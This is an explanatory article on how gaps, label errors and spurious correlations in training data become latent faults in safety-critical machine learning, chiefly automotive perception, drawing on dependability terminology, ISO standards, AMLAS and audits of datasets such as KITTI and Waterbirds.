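# How poor training data becomes a latent fault and then an operational hazard in safety-critical machine learning

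## What a latent fault is when a system learns from data

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars, reactors and radiation therapy machines, can harm people, property or the environment when they fail. Engineers have traditionally built the software in these systems by writing down what it must do and then checking the program against that specification. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples of the task, and an algorithm derives the component's behaviour from them. Gaps and errors in the examples can pass into the component. Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector for cars had almost no pictures of wheelchair users at night. The detector may still pass its tests and work well for months, until a wheelchair user crosses a dark road in front of the car. During those months the detector has a latent fault, a fault that is already present but has not yet produced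 an error anyone has noticed.

### Examples in place of a specification

Developers usually build such components with supervised learning. They pair each input with the correct answer, called its label; for driving, the input may be a camera image and the label "pedestrian". A neural network computes an answer from the image using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts these parameters to lower the "loss", a measure of the network's mistakes on the training data, such as missed objects, misclassified objects and wrong positions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that training seldom brings the loss to zero. Even if it did, the network could still make mistakes on new images after deployment, because the existing statistical guarantees rest on assumptions that do not hold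 in practice.

Engineers accept this because for many tasks nobody can write a complete specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's main standard on malfunctioning electronics, ask what a specification for recognising a pedestrian would contain. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. Partial rules can still be useful. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the system can reject any detection that is. But no one has a set of such rules that fully specifies how to recognise a pedestrian.

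Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, approaches the same difficulty through the requirement. To make a seemingly definite requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" usable, engineers have to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate before the car does something unsafe. These decisions narrow the requirement considerably but do not specify the right output for every possible image, and the training data specify it only for the images they contain.

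The car industry's standard is based on a process in which engineers specify each component fully and check every refinement against the specification above it. Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argue that a training set cannot serve as such a specification because it is necessarily incomplete. They add that the trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. Checking the model against its training set can therefore never reveal what the set leaves out. If the set contains no wheelchair users at night, a detector that overlooks them can still agree with all the data.

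Developers can write requirements for the data, including which conditions the images must show, and check the dataset against them, using coverage as a proxy for completeness. The National Academies committee is cautious about how much this can achieve. In raw pixels, every camera image lies far from every other, so it is hard to define what "covered" means. Many projects also reuse data collected for another purpose.

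### Fault, error, failure, hazard

Dependability engineering has terms for defects that exist long before they have effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that, according to Burton, underlie many safety analysis techniques. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. The input that activates a dormant fault is called its activation pattern.

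Suppose a heating controller's program mishandles 29 February. The bad line of code is the fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the date arrives, the controller computes an impossible day and finds no timetable for it, which is an error. If the boiler then stays off when it should run, the controller has failed. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may not lead to a failure. The system may contain redundancy, intended or accidental. In the controller's case, a separate frost thermostat could start the boiler whatever the date. The system may also overwrite the wrong part of its state before using it, which happens here if the day is mild, nobody wants heat, and the date is correct again by the next morning.

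Their chain runs from fault to error to failure. Safety engineers add a fourth term, hazard, which in its general sense means a potential source of harm. In the example, the hazard is the cold house, and whether it harms anyone depends on how cold it is outside and who is asleep inside.

In the taxonomy, when one component fails, its failure enters the next component as a fault. If a learned detector reports an empty road when the road is occupied, the detector has failed. For the software that plans the car's path, that false report is an external fault. Whether something is called a failure or a fault therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and much confusion in this field comes from leaving that boundary unstated.

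Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to a system's intended purpose, and a written specification of that purpose can itself be faulty. A service may meet its specification exactly and still be unacceptable to its users. Such a failure reveals a fault in the specification, which people may recognise only afterwards, from the consequences. When a dataset replaces the specification, an omission in the data is much like an omission in a specification.

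### From a gap in the data to an unsafe action

Burton, a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, applied this chain to supervised learning, with deep neural networks as his main example. The chain begins with causes in the training data or the model's architecture. Developers may know too little about the inputs that will occur, or conditions in use may differ from those in the data (distributional shift). Developers may also lack an affordable way to check the model's behaviour at the scale required.

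Such causes leave an insufficiency, or model fault, in the trained model, which is a kind of input on which the model meets its safety requirement too rarely. Every learned model makes some mistakes, so one wrong answer is little evidence of a fault. According to the National Academies committee, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, while established software methods let critical subsystems reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹. A requirement on a learned model therefore has to set limits, for instance on the share of pedestrians it may miss or on the number of misses in succession, and the model has a fault if it exceeds those limits on some kind of input. Burton gives the general condition as a formula.

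The insufficiency has no effect until an input exposes it. A triggering condition is a situation in operation that supplies such an input, such as a wheelchair user half hidden by a parked van at dusk, with rain on the lens. The combination may be rare even if each circumstance is ordinary. Avižienis and colleagues described something similar in conventional software, where most of the faults that survive development in large systems are "elusive", with activation conditions so intricate that they rarely occur and are very hard to reproduce.

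The conditions a dataset must cover depend on the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and light in which the developers intend the system to work. A dataset without snow is inadequate and potentially dangerous for a car that will drive in snow, but it may be adequate for a car that stays in a desert city.

Given a triggering condition, the model produces a wrong output. A post-processing step usually follows and may compensate for the error. It may suppress outputs for inputs unlike the training data, repeat the calculation by a different method, or test whether the result is plausible, for example by checking that a detected person does not vanish between video frames. Burton defines the safety-related failure as the point where post-processing does not compensate enough for the wrong output, so that it can lead to an unsafe action. In the example, the component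 reports a clear road and the car does not brake.

Engineers can break this chain by removing the causes before deployment and by stopping the remaining errors from spreading during operation. Burton also lists circumstances that weaken both efforts. For example, data on a rare class of object may be unobtainable, and an opaque model makes it difficult to design good post-processing or to trace a failure to its cause. His model is a framework for such analysis, and he does not measure how often each link fails. He deliberately excludes failing chips and bugs in the software that runs the network, which can produce the same wrong output, and leaves them to the established standards.

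### Fault or insufficiency

Engineers in the car industry would object to calling any of this a "latent fault", because the term already has a meaning there. The chip maker Microchip's glossary of the industry's safety terms, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, defines it as a "multiple-point fault" that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set interval. A multiple-point fault becomes dangerous in combination with another fault. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the engineering software maker Ansys, describes the typical pair as one fault in a safety-related element and an independent one in the mechanism that should keep that element safe. For example, if the circuit that monitors a brake sensor fails without warning, the car still brakes normally and the driver notices nothing, but the car becomes dangerous when the sensor fails too.

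A gap in a dataset can cause harm without a second fault, although weak post-processing in Burton's chain plays a role similar to that of the dead circuit. The deeper objection to calling the gap a latent fault is that nothing has broken. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. A detector that misses the wheelchair user may have sound hardware and bug-free code, and its output is exactly what its parameters determine.

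A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with systems that can behave hazardously even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. It calls the cause a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds: an inadequate specification of the function for the vehicle as a whole, and an inadequate specification or performance of the electronic elements that carry it out. Its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where such causes are relevant. The standard concedes, "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults." It keeps the two separate because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it, whereas ISO 21448 does not make that assumption.

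A component's label determines which analysis it receives. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), all at the chip company Qualcomm, analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, might be divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. A perception module has to judge whether the car is in those conditions. Suppose the module mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly computed trajectory out of its lane.

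An ISO 26262-style analysis rates such an event by severity, exposure (how probable the situation is) and how well people can control it. This event is graded "QM", for quality management, which brings no special safety requirements, because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. The parallel analysis under ISO 21448 gives the same grades for severity and controllability but requires an assessment of the remaining risk because both are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues identify a "latent learning problem" among the possible causes. Their analysis was done on paper, without road data, so it cannot show how often such events happen. It does show how a module can escape scrutiny under ISO 26262 and still be treated as a hazard under ISO 21448.

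A third document, ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, extends both standards to AI components. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it refers to faults and AI errors in the safety analysis but to insufficiencies in the work on datasets. The terms have not settled, so an outsider reading several of the standards is likely to find the same phenomenon under different names.

"Latent fault" is still the better term for following a shortfall from dataset to road, because this section has to explain the time between a defect's arrival and its discovery. "Functional insufficiency" describes a limit without indicating whether anyone knows about it. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues defines a fault as whatever causes an error, whether or not a part is broken. However, it reserves "latent" for undetected errors and calls an inactive fault "dormant". Here, a latent fault may be dormant, or it may already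 be active and causing errors that nobody has noticed. For example, the detector may have missed a dozen wheelchair users on pavements where the car had no need to brake.

The word "fault" draws attention to the learned component and away from cases in which that component works as intended and the vehicle is still dangerous. ISO 21448 also covers drivers who stop paying attention to a partly automated car and drivers who believe a function is on when it is off, and no dataset is at fault in these cases. The word also suggests a defect in one identifiable place, like the bad line in the heating controller, but a model fault can seldom be located that way. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a different result even when the training set stays the same, so a fault that developers have found may shrink, grow or move when they retrain the model.

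### Five stages in the life of a component

ISO/PAS 8800 arranges the work on an AI component as an iterative cycle, in which monitoring after release can send developers back to their requirements and their data. For tracing a single fault, a simpler sequence of five stages is enough:

1. **Data.** Developers decide what the component must handle and then collect, select and label examples, and a condition they omit or mislabel is a data shortfall.
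2. **Training.** The algorithm fits the parameters to those examples, and the shortfall may become a model fault.
3. **Model verification.** Engineers check the trained model against its requirements before they build it into the system, often with test data that share the gaps of the training data.
4. **System integration testing.** They test the component together with sensors, planning, control and human supervision, any of which may compensate for its errors and so conceal them.
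5. **Operation.** The system meets the full variety of its operational design domain, where a triggering condition can activate a fault that every earlier stage let through.

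## How training data fall short

Engineers can examine a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. It contains camera images or laser scans, their labels, and perhaps notes on where and when the recordings were made. To judge whether the data fall short, engineers need a list of qualities to check and a description of what the finished component has to do.

The *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, lists 24 properties that data may need for a system to operate safely. The list covers all kinds of data, but five properties matter most for training data. Data have integrity if they are correct, true and unaltered, and are complete if nothing is missing. They are consistent if they follow a common view of the world, such as using the same units throughout, and timely if they are as up to date as the use requires. Fidelity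 is how well they match the real thing they model.

Researchers at the University of York use a shorter list. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component, which means a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS has four criteria for data:

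- Relevance is how far the data represent the environment and the system in which the component will work.
- Completeness is whether the data show every class of object under all the conditions that matter, such as fog or glare.
- Accuracy concerns variations in collection, processing and labelling that could undermine the safety requirements.
- Balance concerns the number of samples in each class.

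The two vocabularies only partly match. A wrong label is a loss of accuracy in AMLAS but a loss of integrity in the club's table of properties, where accuracy means sufficient detail for the intended use. Neither document matches its terms to the other's, so the matching below is a judgement.

| Shortfall | Where it usually arises | Property lost (club) | AMLAS criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or rare conditions | Collection | Completeness | Completeness, balance |
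| Wrong or inconsistent labels | Annotation | Integrity, consistency | Accuracy |
| No label for a kind of object | Design of the label scheme, curation | Fidelity | Relevance |
| Misleading correlations | Collection, curation | Fidelity | Completeness |
| Sensors unlike those in use | Collection | Fidelity, resolution | Relevance |
| Data out of date when used | Curation | Timeliness | Relevance |
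| Synthetic data unlike real scenes | Curation | Fidelity | Relevance |

Annotation here means attaching the labels. Curation means everything a team does to turn recordings into a dataset, such as selecting, filtering, merging and supplementing them.

### Conditions that are missing or rare

Every kilometre of driving data costs money. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats collection as an optimisation problem: covering the required combinations of conditions with as little driving as possible. A team that works this way collects what its requirements list. If nobody listed wheelchair users at night, the team will not plan drives to find them.

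Listing a condition does not guarantee finding it either. In the previous edition of its guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) pointed out that rare, hazardous cases may never occur while a team is recording, because engineers have worked to make them unlikely. Staging them may be too dangerous or too expensive.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. One specialist said that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night. Another said that nobody can write labelling guidelines for scenarios nobody has foreseen. Privacy rules can widen these gaps in coverage, because teams unsure how to interpret them may leave out sensitive images. The interviews show that practitioners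 recognise the problem, but they don't measure how many night or rain images a given dataset lacks.

Combinations of conditions quickly become scarce, even in a large dataset. If one frame in ten shows night, one in ten shows rain and one in a thousand shows a wheelchair user, and the three are independent, then a million frames contain about ten with all three. At ten frames a second, those ten may come from one second of video of one person.

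The numbers are just as difficult for a team that starts from its requirements. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a road-sign detector for British roads. They name six conditions that affect it, including four levels of rain and three levels of damage to the sign, and require images of each viable combination. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the impossible ones are removed, and under AMLAS, the images should cover the conditions for every class of sign. In the example, the dataset has too few images with heavy rain. A check for balance would not have revealed this, because a dataset with the same number of images for every sign is balanced even if all its stop signs were photographed in sunshine.

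### Objects that nobody labelled

In most driving datasets, annotators mark each object with a bounding box (a rectangle in an image or a cuboid in a laser scan) and a class such as "car". Several recent audits examined KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012 that developers still use widely.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had all 7,481 of KITTI's training images annotated again, along with images from Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. Annotators took one class at a time and marked every object that might belong to it. They did this in three rounds, seeing the earlier marks and adding what was missing. Other people drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects rose 60 percent in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, and 5.1 percent in Cityscapes.

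Penquitt and colleagues then sorted the differences into three kinds of error. The percentages below are relative to the original number of labels. The "clear" rows count only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class has a probability of at least 0.8, based on the annotators' pooled answers.

| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
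| KITTI, clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 60 percent figure includes objects that the new annotators labelled in regions KITTI's creators had marked "don't care". Many of the added objects are small or partly hidden. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main kind of error in all the datasets they studied, but in KITTI this is true only if small and doubtful objects are counted. Among clear objects, misplaced boxes are more than twice as common as missing labels. The Cityscapes figures for misplaced boxes and wrong classes may be too low, since only its validation images went through the full procedure.

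A much smaller audit found the same kinds of objects missing. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that manually correcting 97 KITTI images raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. Of the 430 new boxes, 425 were for cars, mostly distant, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18 percent of pedestrian annotations in the original KITTI are missing or inaccurate.

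Objects that appear small in an image can still be important. For a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at a distance of about 31 metres (720 × 1.7 ÷ 40). Beyond that distance, the stricter count would leave out any standing adult of that height. A car at 50 km/h covers 31 metres in a little over two seconds.

The corrected labels are also incomplete. Experts who reviewed 600 of the KITTI images estimated that the original labels missed 41.5 percent of all visible objects and that the corrected ones still missed 11.6 percent. The "don't care" regions may do no harm in a benchmark whose rules exclude them, but a developer who reuses the data and overlooks the marking will treat a row of unlabelled cars as empty road.

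### Labels that are misplaced or inconsistent

Some bounding boxes are in the wrong place because of how the sensor works. Many self-driving cars carry a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A full scan of the surroundings typically takes 100 milliseconds. All the boxes in a scan share one timestamp, although the laser hit different objects at different moments. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during the scan. If an annotator fits the car's box to points that the lidar measured 30 milliseconds after the timestamp, the box is 0.9 metres too far ahead, even though it fits the points on the screen.

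Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found misplaced 3D boxes around vehicles in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. They estimated how each vehicle was moving and shifted its boxes to fit both the motion and the laser points. Some original boxes were off by as much as 2.5 metres. The errors lay mainly along the direction of travel and tended to grow with speed, as expected if timing were the cause.

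The 2.5-metre figure is a maximum from only ten sequences per dataset. For Argoverse 2, the researchers chose the ten with the fastest traffic. They also measured the error against their own corrected boxes, because no independent record of the true positions existed. Most of the other driving datasets they considered lack verifiability, in the club's terms, because they do not record when the lidar measured each point. Without those times, the error is very difficult even to diagnose.

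Other disagreements come from different conventions about what a box should include. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a Toyota Prius in the Waymo Open Dataset whose box is 0.4 metres wider than the car's factory width because it includes the side mirrors. The box of a Ford pickup is 0.92 metres too tall, apparently because of an antenna. Such boxes can be defended, since software that steers through a narrow gap has to allow for mirrors, but the dataset becomes inconsistent when only some annotators include them.

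Classes cause similar trouble. One of the specialists whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that different people might label the same vehicle a car, a truck or a van. The researchers trace such errors to vague boundaries between classes, tired annotators and weak checking. Software that proposes a class can add to them, because people tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues tested this by collecting some answers without a suggestion. The effect was clear for some everyday photographs, such as those of kitchen objects, and weak or absent in KITTI. (In test data, wrong labels also distort the scores by which engineers judge a model.)

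### Objects with no place in the label scheme

Someone has to decide which classes exist before annotation starts. One interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues of doubts about whether to annotate a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. If the scheme offers only "pedestrian" and "cyclist", one annotator may choose the first, another the second, and a third may leave the rider out. If a delivery drone's label scheme has classes for buildings, trees, vehicles and people but none for overhead wires, the wires remain part of the background even when every label is correct.

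Checking labels will rarely reveal a missing class, because the checkers use the same list of classes. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators searched KITTI for seven classes and did not count anything outside them. The AMLAS criteria of balance and completeness also start from the existing list. Relevance is the criterion most likely to expose the problem, provided that someone compares the list with what is on the road or in the air.

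Curation can remove distinctions that the data once contained. In the road-sign example, some wildlife warnings have too few images, so the team merges them into one class. This restores the balance, but the dataset no longer separates a sign for deer from a sign for ducks. The loss is probably harmless here, since the driver should slow down for either, but merging two speed limits could be dangerous because each requires a different response.

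### Correlations created by the collection

The way a team gathers data can create patterns that do not hold in the real world, even if every image is genuine and every label correct. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains two ways this happens. The paper studies anomaly detection in electrical switchgear, but the reasoning also applies to driving and flying.

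Confounding occurs when two things appear together because they share a cause. Suppose a drone company films people at its test field, where all the staff wear orange vests, and films empty ground elsewhere. Every person in the data then wears an orange vest, because the choice of site determines both whether people appear and what they wear.

Selection bias can arise later, when a curator keeps only some of the recordings. For example, a set of 1,000 short driving clips might include 100 in which a pedestrian steps into the road and 100 in which low sun dazzles the driver. The two events are independent, so both happen in 10 clips. The driver brakes whenever either happens. To save on labelling, the curator keeps only the 190 clips in which the driver braked.

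| | Clips with glare | Share with a pedestrian | Clips without glare | Share with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 clips | 100 | 10% | 900 | 10% |
| The 190 kept clips | 100 | 10% | 90 | 100% |

In the full recordings, glare is unrelated to whether a pedestrian is present, but in the kept clips it strongly predicts a clear road. More driving with the same filter would reproduce the pattern. Similar filters are common. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers flag the cases a deployed model got wrong, send them back for relabelling and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it also selects which cases enter the training data.

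A label audit cannot find such a correlation, because no label is wrong. The AMLAS requirement to cover combinations of conditions could expose it, but only if someone thought to list glare, or the colour of people's clothing, as a relevant condition. Heyn and colleagues add that several causal structures can fit the same data equally well. Engineers need knowledge from outside the dataset to choose between them.

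### Data from another sensor, another year or a simulator

In Paterson and colleagues' example, the road-sign images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera from the one the British vehicle will carry. The team removes images of signs that do not occur in Britain, but this does not supply the signs that only Britain has. It accepts the camera difference because the performance is comparable and the resolution identical. A sceptical reviewer might want more evidence, since the lens, exposure and mounting height also affect the image. Abbaspour and colleagues note that heavy trucks face particular difficulties both close to the vehicle and at long range, so recordings from a passenger car may suit them poorly. A similar mismatch occurs if a team films from a drone with a stabilised camera and then deploys a cheaper drone whose camera shakes with the frame.

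Sensors also change with age and weather, so a dataset collected with new, clean cameras does not represent a vehicle that has been in service for some time. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2025 edition lists ageing, temperature, humidity, fog and snow among the influences that can degrade sensor output, and advises developers to include realistic examples of these variations in the training data.

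Data can be out of date before training begins, usually when a team reuses an existing dataset. KITTI's street scenes were recorded before rental e-scooters spread through cities, so training on them today leaves a gap that did not exist when the images were new. According to the 2025 edition, data often have a lifetime, which may end on a fixed date or run out gradually as the data become less useful. A team can notice that data are out of date only if the files show when and where the recording took place. One specialist interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues warned that older datasets become outdated or inconsistent without proper metadata.

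Developers often fill gaps with synthetic data, which are artificial images or sensor readings, typically from a simulator. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports in a driving simulator and adds intense glare and heavy fog. The road-sign team makes up for its shortage of heavy-rain data in the same way. Synthetic scenes may do very well on integrity because the simulator places every object and can therefore label it exactly.

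Simulated values can differ from real ones in accuracy, resolution or timing, as the club's 2025 edition points out. A simulator may draw realistic streaks of rain but omit the drops on the lens or the spray behind a lorry. Adding synthetic images to fill a gap in the data can also create a new correlation. If nearly all the heavy-rain images are synthetic, heavy rain will nearly always appear with the smooth surfaces of computer graphics, and counting the rainy images won't reveal the problem.

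### Why "poor" depends on the use

The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* requires training data to suit both the operational design domain and the component's safety requirements. Neither a dataset's size nor its error rate is enough on its own to show that it suits both.

A dataset might contain a million frames, nearly all from motorways, with carefully labelled vehicles and only a few dozen children. The scarcity of children is a small but real gap for a function that keeps a car in its lane on motorways, because families do get out of broken-down cars. The same gap makes the dataset unfit for a shuttle bus that passes a school. Children are short and step out from between parked cars, so they are often small and half hidden in the image. Small, half-hidden objects account for most of what the original annotators of the KITTI driving dataset left out.

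Other shortfalls matter more at motorway speeds. If the timing of a bounding box is off by 30 milliseconds, the box is 0.9 metres out of place at 108 km/h but 0.25 metres at 30 km/h, so labels that are precise enough for the shuttle may be too imprecise for the motorway. Missing labels on distant cars hardly matter for a parking aid, but an automated truck has to detect those cars early enough to stop.

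An average over the whole dataset hides these differences. Engineers need to know the error rate for each important slice, a subset of the data that shares a condition, such as children at dusk, and how much harm a mistake there could do. The audits of KITTI and Cityscapes divide the errors they found by type and object size, which helps, but a safety engineer would also want them divided by distance, light and potential harm.

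The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns in its 2025 edition that data are easy to reuse in a new context, but the argument that they are fit for purpose is much harder to reuse. If a company extends its motorway driving function to town streets and keeps the old dataset, the data become inadequate even though they have not changed.

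## How training turns a data shortfall into a fault in the model

A dataset with too few children in it does no harm until developers train a model on it. How the shortage then affects the model depends largely on the quantity the training algorithm is designed to minimise.

### What the average counts

The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation, searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training data as a mixture of groups. The average loss R is then a weighted sum:

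R = Σ p_g × R_g

Here p_g is the share of the data in group g, and R_g is the average loss within that group. If a thousand frames in a million show children at night, p_g for that group is 0.001, so the group gets 0.1 percent of the weight.

Suppose the algorithm has to choose between two pedestrian detectors, and every mistake costs one unit of loss.

| | Errors, children at night (0.1% of data) | Errors, everything else (99.9%) | Average |
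|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50% | 2.0% | 2.05% |
| Detector B | 5% | 2.5% | 2.50% |

Detector B makes a tenth as many mistakes on children at night, but training favours A. The formula has no term for how much harm a mistake could cause. Engineers can add one by multiplying each group's loss by a severity factor, and training then favours B once a mistake about a child at night counts 12 times as much as any other. They can do this only for groups they have thought of and labelled in the data. The National Academies committee wants public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. It also wants training methods that keep risk (harm multiplied by probability) below a set limit however the mix of scenarios changes, and it lists such methods as a research gap.

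If a network is large enough to fit every training example, every R_g is close to zero, whatever its weight, so the formula's pressure on the model disappears. Errors then show up only on new inputs.

### Conditions with no data

If a group is absent from the data, its p_g is zero, and the model's behaviour on that group does not affect the training loss. That behaviour depends instead on how the model extrapolates from other inputs.

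Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested this with rendered images of 30 realistic 3D models of things found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They showed the images to Inception-v3, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. The network correctly named 83 percent of the images rendered from ordinary viewpoints. When the researchers rotated and moved each object at random, the median accuracy over the 30 objects fell to 3.09 percent. Turning an object by about eight degrees was sometimes enough to change a right answer into a wrong one.

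Random poses include buses that are upside down or far away, so the 3 percent figure doesn't estimate accuracy on a road. But the researchers also reproduced misclassified poses from real photographs, and a self-driving car may encounter an overturned bus. Adding the misclassified images to the training data did little to improve classification of other objects in the same class.

Extrapolation follows a pattern more often than such results suggest. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that a network's outputs tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The paper attributes the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, which fade from layer to layer until the network's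 built-in constants dominate the output.

Kang and colleagues interpret this default as the most cautious prediction, but for a pedestrian detector it could be the opposite. The best guess a classifier can make without looking at the input is the share of each class in the training labels. If 98 of every 100 image patches in the data show no pedestrian, the default is "98 percent no pedestrian", and a detector that falls back on it for an unfamiliar input will report a clear road. Developers can choose the loss so that the default is a safe response. Kang and colleagues tried this with some success, but they also found exceptions to the pattern, including images deliberately altered to deceive a network.

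### Conditions with few data

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2 percent) show a waterbird on land. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to minimise average loss in three ways: until it fitted the data completely, with a strong penalty on large parameters, and with early stopping.

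| Training | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to completion | 100% correct | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Early stop | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |

The lower two rows show the effect of the weighted sum. When a network cannot fit every group, training leaves errors in the group where they add least to the sum, so the average hardly gets worse. In the top row, the network fits every group's training images perfectly but still fails on two in five new images from the worst group, because it has fitted those particular training images without learning patterns that carry over to others.

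More images do not necessarily fix this. In a set of 162,770 celebrity portraits, the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 images. A network trained to recognise hair colour was 94.8 percent accurate overall but only 41.1 percent accurate on the group where it performed worst.

The training objective matters as well as the number of images. When Sagawa and colleagues minimised the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, again with the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds images rose from 21.3 to 84.6 percent without more data. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, though, because the background in Waterbirds is also a misleading clue to the kind of bird.

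### Wrong labels

The training algorithm cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) notes that deep networks easily fit even a random labelling of their training data. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network that fits them must be storing individual labels, and a network can store an annotator's mistakes in the same way.

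The model's behavior on new inputs depends on whether the labeling mistakes are scattered or systematic. Under the usual classification loss, the best output for a set of similar-looking inputs is the share of them that carry the label. If annotators overlook 20 percent of distant cars, the best output for a distant car is 0.8, and a detector that reports anything above 0.5 still reports it. If they overlook 60 percent, the best output falls to 0.4, and the detector misses distant cars as a rule. KITTI's original labels omitted an estimated 41.5 percent of visible objects, and the share may well be over half for small or partly hidden ones.

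The damage from faulty training data can be hard to measure afterwards. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the code of ST-P3, a path planner that other researchers often use as a baseline, contained partly wrong reference paths. ST-P3's planned positions were off by 2.65 metres on average, while a rule that continues straight at the current speed was off by 0.83 metres. But the wrong paths were in both the training and evaluation data, so these figures don't show how much the errors worsened the planner itself.

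Wrong labels also complicate training methods meant to help rare groups. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has much noisier labels than the rest, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group may severely overfit the noise.

### Misleading correlations

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no causal connection to it. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a model that mistakes dogs for wolves because the dogs are standing in snow.

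Training on average loss rewards shortcuts. In the 190 driving clips that the curator retained from the original 1,000, glare strongly predicted a clear road. A model that answered "clear" when glare was present and "pedestrian" when it was absent would be right on 180 of the 190 clips, or 95 percent, but on only 180 of the original 1,000, or 18 percent.

Li and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in planners trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. One of them, VAD, predicts the car's path over the next three seconds from camera images and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning. They altered VAD's inputs and compared its predicted paths with the path the human driver took.

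| Input to VAD | Average distance from the driver's path |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m |

When the images were blank, the part of the network that detects objects failed completely, but the planned path barely changed. Zhai, Feng and colleagues had already shown in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) that a planner without camera or lidar input could match planners that had them. This happens because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 percent of nuScenes, and carrying on as before is nearly always the right answer.

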